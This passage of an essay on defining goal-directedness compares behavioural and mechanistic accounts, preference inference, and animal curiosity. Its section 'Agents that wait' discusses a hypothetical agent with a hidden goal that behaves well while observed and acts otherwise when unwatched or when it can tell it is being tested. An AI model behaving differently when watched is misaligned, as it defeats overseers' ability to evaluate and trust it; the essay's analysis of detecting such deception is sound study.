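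| Flexibility | Adapting its plans as circumstances change | A little | Yes |

The planner is clearly the more goal-directed robot by these criteria, which is also what we concluded from the robots' behaviour. We would expect this agreement because we can test several of the abilities from the outside. Swapping the buttons tests flexibility, and the lever tests scale. Ngo says his list is only a starting point, and a system can have a lot of one ability and little of another. He thinks a calculator probably has none of them, while a satnav that steers drivers away from traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent.

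*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses a simpler criterion, whether we can separate an agent into a goal and a process that pursues it. It illustrates the difference between behavioural and mechanistic descriptions with two kinds of automata, which are simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads from the current state to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and accepts the string if any path through them ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings but may need far more states. For example, checking whether the tenth symbol from the end of a string is a 1 takes 11 states in a nondeterministic automaton and 1,024 in a deterministic one.

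So if a machine accepts exactly those strings, the simplest description of its behaviour is nondeterministic, even if the machine itself is deterministic and has 1,024 states. Similarly, the simplest description of an agent's behaviour might mention a goal even if there is no goal inside the agent.

One way to look for a separate goal is to try to replace it. If we change the planner's goal from seeing many cells to seeing few, and leave its route-finding alone, it will go back and forth between two cells. The tally robot will do the same if we make it prefer the higher tally, so it also has a part we could call its goal. But that goal is to step onto cells with low tallies, and nothing inside the robot represents how many cells it has seen. On a mechanistic account, then, probably only the planner has the goal of seeing new cells. On the behavioural account, the tally robot has that goal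 too, to the extent that it reliably finds new cells.

The two approaches also treat far-sightedness differently. The essay leaves it out of mechanistic goal-directedness because a far-sighted agent may differ from a short-sighted one only in a single number that sets how much it values the future. A planner that looked only ten steps ahead would have no reason to pull our lever, since the new wing is 14 steps away even if the planner starts beside the lever. On a mechanistic account, this planner could be as goal-directed as one that looks 25 steps ahead, but it is less goal-directed when judged by what it brings about.

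The essay conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness occur together when goals are complicated enough and environments are varied enough. Whether this is true depends on how much an agent can achieve with a collection of simple rules, which the essay leaves open. A maze-solver, for example, might use good rules of thumb or search systematically, following each path to its end before going back to try another. The essay presents these as two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, but Shimi objected that they would behave differently in some mazes, which would mean they match only in the mazes that someone has tried.

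We can't try every maze. Looking inside can help, because if we read the rules of thumb, we may be able to design a maze where they fail. Ngo made a similar point about AlphaGo. It would be hard to tell the full program from one of its networks playing without search, just by watching their games, but knowing which is which helps us predict how they will play in new positions.

### Three explanations for one choice

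Even if we know everything an agent does, we can't always tell what it wants. Suppose a robot always chooses a door to a new room over a door to a familiar one. It would do this if it preferred new rooms, but also if it preferred familiar rooms and was so bad at getting what it wanted that it always picked the wrong door.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this argument general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which says how much it values each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. (Here "planner" means any way of getting from what an agent wants to what it does, however foolish.) If the agent's policy is π, an explanation of its behaviour is any pair that satisfies

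p(R) = π

For every reward function, there is a planner that produces π. The simplest ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann also give three explanations that work for every policy. For our robot, they are as follows.

| Value of the new room | Value of the familiar room | How the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the more valuable room |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the less valuable room |
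| 0 | 0 | Picks the new room whatever the values are |

The three explanations predict the same choice in every building, so watching the robot in more buildings can't help us decide between them. This differs from the triviality problem, where we assumed the agent was competent and we could invent a goal to fit whatever it did. The difficulty now is that we don't know how competent the agent is, and it can remain even if only a couple of goals are sensible.

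Suppose we want to help the robot by opening one of the doors, and it gets a reward of 1 from the room it likes and −1 from the other. If we choose wrongly, it ends up 2 points worse off than it could have been. If we toss a coin, it ends up 1 point worse off on average, which is half the maximum. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann cite shows that we can't guarantee better than this in general, because whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

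Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation of a policy contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The three explanations above need only a few instructions beyond the policy itself, so they are close to the shortest possible. An explanation that matched our ordinary judgements about a person's wishes and biases would probably be longer, presumably because it would also have to say which actions were mistakes. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the opposite but chooses as if those wishes were reversed, and so does all the same things, mistakes included. These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is very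 short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about people's wishes or rationality that we can't get from observation alone. They think humans already share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

When a commenter raised this result as an objection to defining goal-directedness by behaviour, Shimi answered that he was already making strong assumptions by taking Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as rational given its goals and beliefs. That assumption rules out the robot that always picks the room it likes less. He also hoped to measure how focused a system is on each possible goal, with a penalty for goals so broad that almost anything achieves them. He admitted that two goals might still tie and that he didn't know how to choose between them.

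Looking inside may not remove the need for assumptions either. Suppose we open up the robot and find that it gives each room a number and goes to the room with the lowest. The robot is choosing badly if the number is a reward and well if it is a penalty, and the code need not contain anything that shows which it is.

All three explanations describe a robot that finds its way to new rooms in every building, so on the behavioural account it is directed at new rooms whichever explanation we prefer. Which explanation is right matters more if we want to help the agent. Someone who has smoked for twenty years may want to stop, and a helper who judged only by the smoking would buy them cigarettes. What they say about wanting to stop is also behaviour, but we need assumptions to treat it as better evidence of what they want than the smoking is.

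### Agents that wait

An agent may also behave differently when it matters. Suppose a museum robot spends its days visiting galleries it hasn't seen, but would go to the vault if the guards left the building. Watching it during opening hours wouldn't reveal this.

A commenter on Shimi's later essay asked how his view could deal with an agent that has a hidden goal, since it could temporarily behave in almost any way. Shimi replied that the agent would eventually have to act in a goal-directed way to accomplish its goal. That is true, but it may not do so until it is too late for the museum, and it may never do so if the guards never leave.

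The behavioural account can describe the robot, because the robot's policy includes what it would do without guards, but it is hard to find out what that is. Sending the guards away for a test won't help if the robot can tell that it is a test. The commenter suggested that limits on computing power might restrict how well one system can pretend to be another, and that we could trust a system's behaviour much more if we could tell from its structure that it wasn't deceiving us. Shimi wasn't sure that we could detect deception. Still, examining the robot's program makes sense in the museum case, because finding a line that checks for guards would be very informative.

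### Whose goal is it?

We also have to decide which system we are judging. Soares, posting as So8res (2023), argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system good at long, difficult tasks will keep steering towards some target despite obstacles, which is what he meant by wanting. Christiano objected that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most of something without wanting that thing. If it answers just as well when we ask how to get something else, it may simply be good at predicting what actions lead to.

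Suppose the planner in our corridor gets its routes from a separate planning service. We ask the service first for the route that shows the robot the most cells, then for the route that shows it the fewest, and the service sends each one. The service, the robot and our request together form a system that seeks whatever we asked for, but the service by itself seems to have neither goal.

In an earlier comment, which one reader quoted in reply, Soares explained why he thought this separation would be hard to maintain. The world is too unpredictable for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. If a route has 30 doors and each may be locked or open, full instructions would have to cover more than a billion combinations. So the service would have to keep receiving new observations and choosing the next step, or recommend running some other reasoner that did. Either way, Soares thought,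 something has to reason its way past the obstacles as they arise, and that is what we should worry about.

Another commenter saw no important difference between asking a question once and asking it again whenever something changes. They imagined an AI that works on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work. Such an AI might want good ratings, or want nothing in particular, without wanting the project to succeed. They compared it to a company, which can pursue a long-term plan even if some employees don't care about it. Someone replied that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs, so the company still depends on wants of some kind.

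Another reply was that an AI that pursues whatever we ask for does want it, even though we can see and change what it wants. On this view, Soares was right that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting, and whether we can control the wants is a separate question. Christiano answered that arguments about the dangers of AI depend on our being unable to control what an AI wants. If "wanting" covers a system that changes its aim whenever we change our request, showing that an AI wants something tells us little about whether it is dangerous.

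On the behavioural account, whether a route-planning service has a goal depends on where we draw the boundary, because the service and the larger system that includes our request have different policies. The request is part of the service's history but is built into the larger system. We can therefore test the service by changing the request and checking whether anything in its behaviour stays constant. If every route passed the service's own power supply, for example, that would suggest it had a goal of its own. The mechanistic approach needs a boundary too. Inside the service alone, we would find a search but no fixed goal, because the goal arrives with each request.

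### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system. Many of their objections to behavioural measures involve a mouse in a grid that may or may not want cheese. If there is no cheese in the grid, every way of moving does equally well, so we can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one just wandering. The same happens if we replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, or the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

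These are fair objections to judging an agent in a single setting, but the behavioural account also covers other settings. We can put cheese in the grid and see what the mouse does, or move the black hole far enough away for the mouse to avoid it. The stone will do nothing in any setting, which is a good reason to say it has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure could help here, since it compares what an agent does with what it could do. But the measure is undefined for the stone, because it divides by the difference between the stone's best and random results, which is zero.

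A more serious objection is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any do? Does it want to eat the cheese now, or would it be content to claim it for later? A tennis player may want just to win, or to win by a certain margin or within an hour. We can answer each of these questions with another experiment, but we could go on asking them forever. The same is true of our novelty-seeker, which might want new rooms, new colours, or new rooms with windows.

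This shows that we will never completely describe what the mouse wants, but we can still know some things about it. If the mouse ignores a toy and crosses a maze for any kind of cheese, we have learned something that holds whether or not it would also like cream cheese. And if nothing the mouse would ever do distinguishes two descriptions of its goal, we don't have to choose between them on the behavioural account.

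Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can watch each other. If one turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. The measures they examine assume a single agent, and methods that allow for several agents soon need too much computation. This limits the measures, but we could still test for bluffing by removing the second mouse and seeing whether the first now goes straight to the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

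Rajcic and Søgaard have separate objections to mechanistic measures. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a method that detects the goal in one may miss it in another. This seems right, and it supports defining goals by behaviour. They also cite a study by El-Gaby and colleagues, which found brain activity in mice that tracked an animal's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it.

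Another objection is that the content of a goal may depend on the agent's surroundings. A mouse might search for cheese while being aware only that it wants something yellow. In a grid where cheese is the only yellow thing, we might not learn that the mouse was looking for cheese by examining its brain. But if we added a yellow ball and the mouse were just as interested in it, it would seem more accurate to say that the mouse was after yellow things all along. Another example is harder to test in this way. An astronaut flying to the Evening Star is also flying to Venus, whether or not she knows it, and we can't move one without moving the other.

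Rajcic and Søgaard trained as many as 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks don't encode their goals directly.

This seems too strong. The weights determine what a network does, so if the two tasks require different answers, we should be able to identify a network's task by running it on a few examples. The weights would then contain the information, and the classifier would have failed to extract it. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used, though they got the same result with two kinds. It is also a stretch to say that a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal. The experiment is some evidence that reading goals from raw weights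 is difficult, but it is little evidence about agents that plan.

Rajcic and Søgaard's general conclusion is partly right. As the formal measures showed, an agent's score depends on which goals the observer includes. But two observers who choose the same goals and method will get the same score, and what the mouse does when someone moves the cheese doesn't depend on either of them. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state their assumptions. They would rather study agents in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without defining the agents' goals. This is close to the perturbation tests a behaviourally minded researcher would use anyway.

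### What a curious animal represents

Curiosity is a good case for comparing the two approaches because philosophers who agree that many animals are curious disagree about what goes on inside them. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Peter Carruthers and colleagues accept that curiosity aims at knowledge, in the sense that its function is to produce knowledge and gaining knowledge satisfies it. But a curious creature doesn't have to represent knowing as its goal. Hunger aims at nutrients in the same sense, but a hungry animal may simply want to eat the thing in front of it.

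According to the first of three theories of curiosity, a curious animal wants to know something, so it has to represent its own state of knowledge. But monkeys and pigeons will give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't affect it, and researchers disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind. According to the second theory, curiosity is a desire-like state directed at a question, such as where the food is. This requires less of the animal, but a simple question has either been answered or not, whereas a young rat's curiosity about a maze fades gradually. A defender could say that the rat has a more complicated question in mind, about how to find its way around well enough, but this seems a lot to attribute to a rat, let alone a bee.

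Carruthers and colleagues prefer a third theory, in which a signal in an animal's brain registers that it has failed to recognise something and triggers urges to look, approach or sniff. This involves neither questions nor thoughts about knowledge. The animal finds these actions attractive and what it learns from them rewarding. As it learns more, the signal and the urges weaken.

Jennifer Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, defends the older idea that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, in a form that doesn't require animals to think about their own minds. She describes curiosity as an appetite for surprise. Animals learn when events violate their expectations, so an animal that seeks surprises is in effect seeking knowledge. Her notion of surprise is narrower than the formula in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, where agents kept getting rewards from random results. She thinks television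 static isn't surprising, since nobody expects any particular pattern of dots.

Nagel criticised an earlier, question-based version of Carruthers's view for treating curiosity too much as a reaction. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food explored fresh bedding before they ate, and other rats crossed an electrified floor to reach new areas. Nagel doubts that something unexpected had to prompt them. The newer theory partly answers this objection, because exploring can become attractive in advance if it has been rewarding before. To test this, we could raise animals with very little to discover and see whether they still look for new things when nothing unfamiliar is in sight.

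Behaviour can also show that curiosity isn't just a liking for varied actions. Nagel describes an experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people waited for four minutes in a room with 30 pens. Ten had red stickers and gave a mild electric shock when clicked, ten had green stickers and were harmless, and ten had yellow stickers and might each do either. On average, people clicked 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green and 1.0 red. Anyone who only wanted variety could have switched between red and green, but the yellow pens offered the chance to find out what would happen.

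None of this shows whether a bee on an exploratory flight represents a question, but on the behavioural account it can be goal-directed without doing so. If all three theories that Carruthers and colleagues compare predicted the same flights, the bee would be equally goal-directed whichever was true. Someone who requires an explicit representation of the goal would need evidence from neuroscience to decide. If the third theory were right, they might have to say that the bee finds looking around attractive, and that only its evolution explains why this leads to knowledge.
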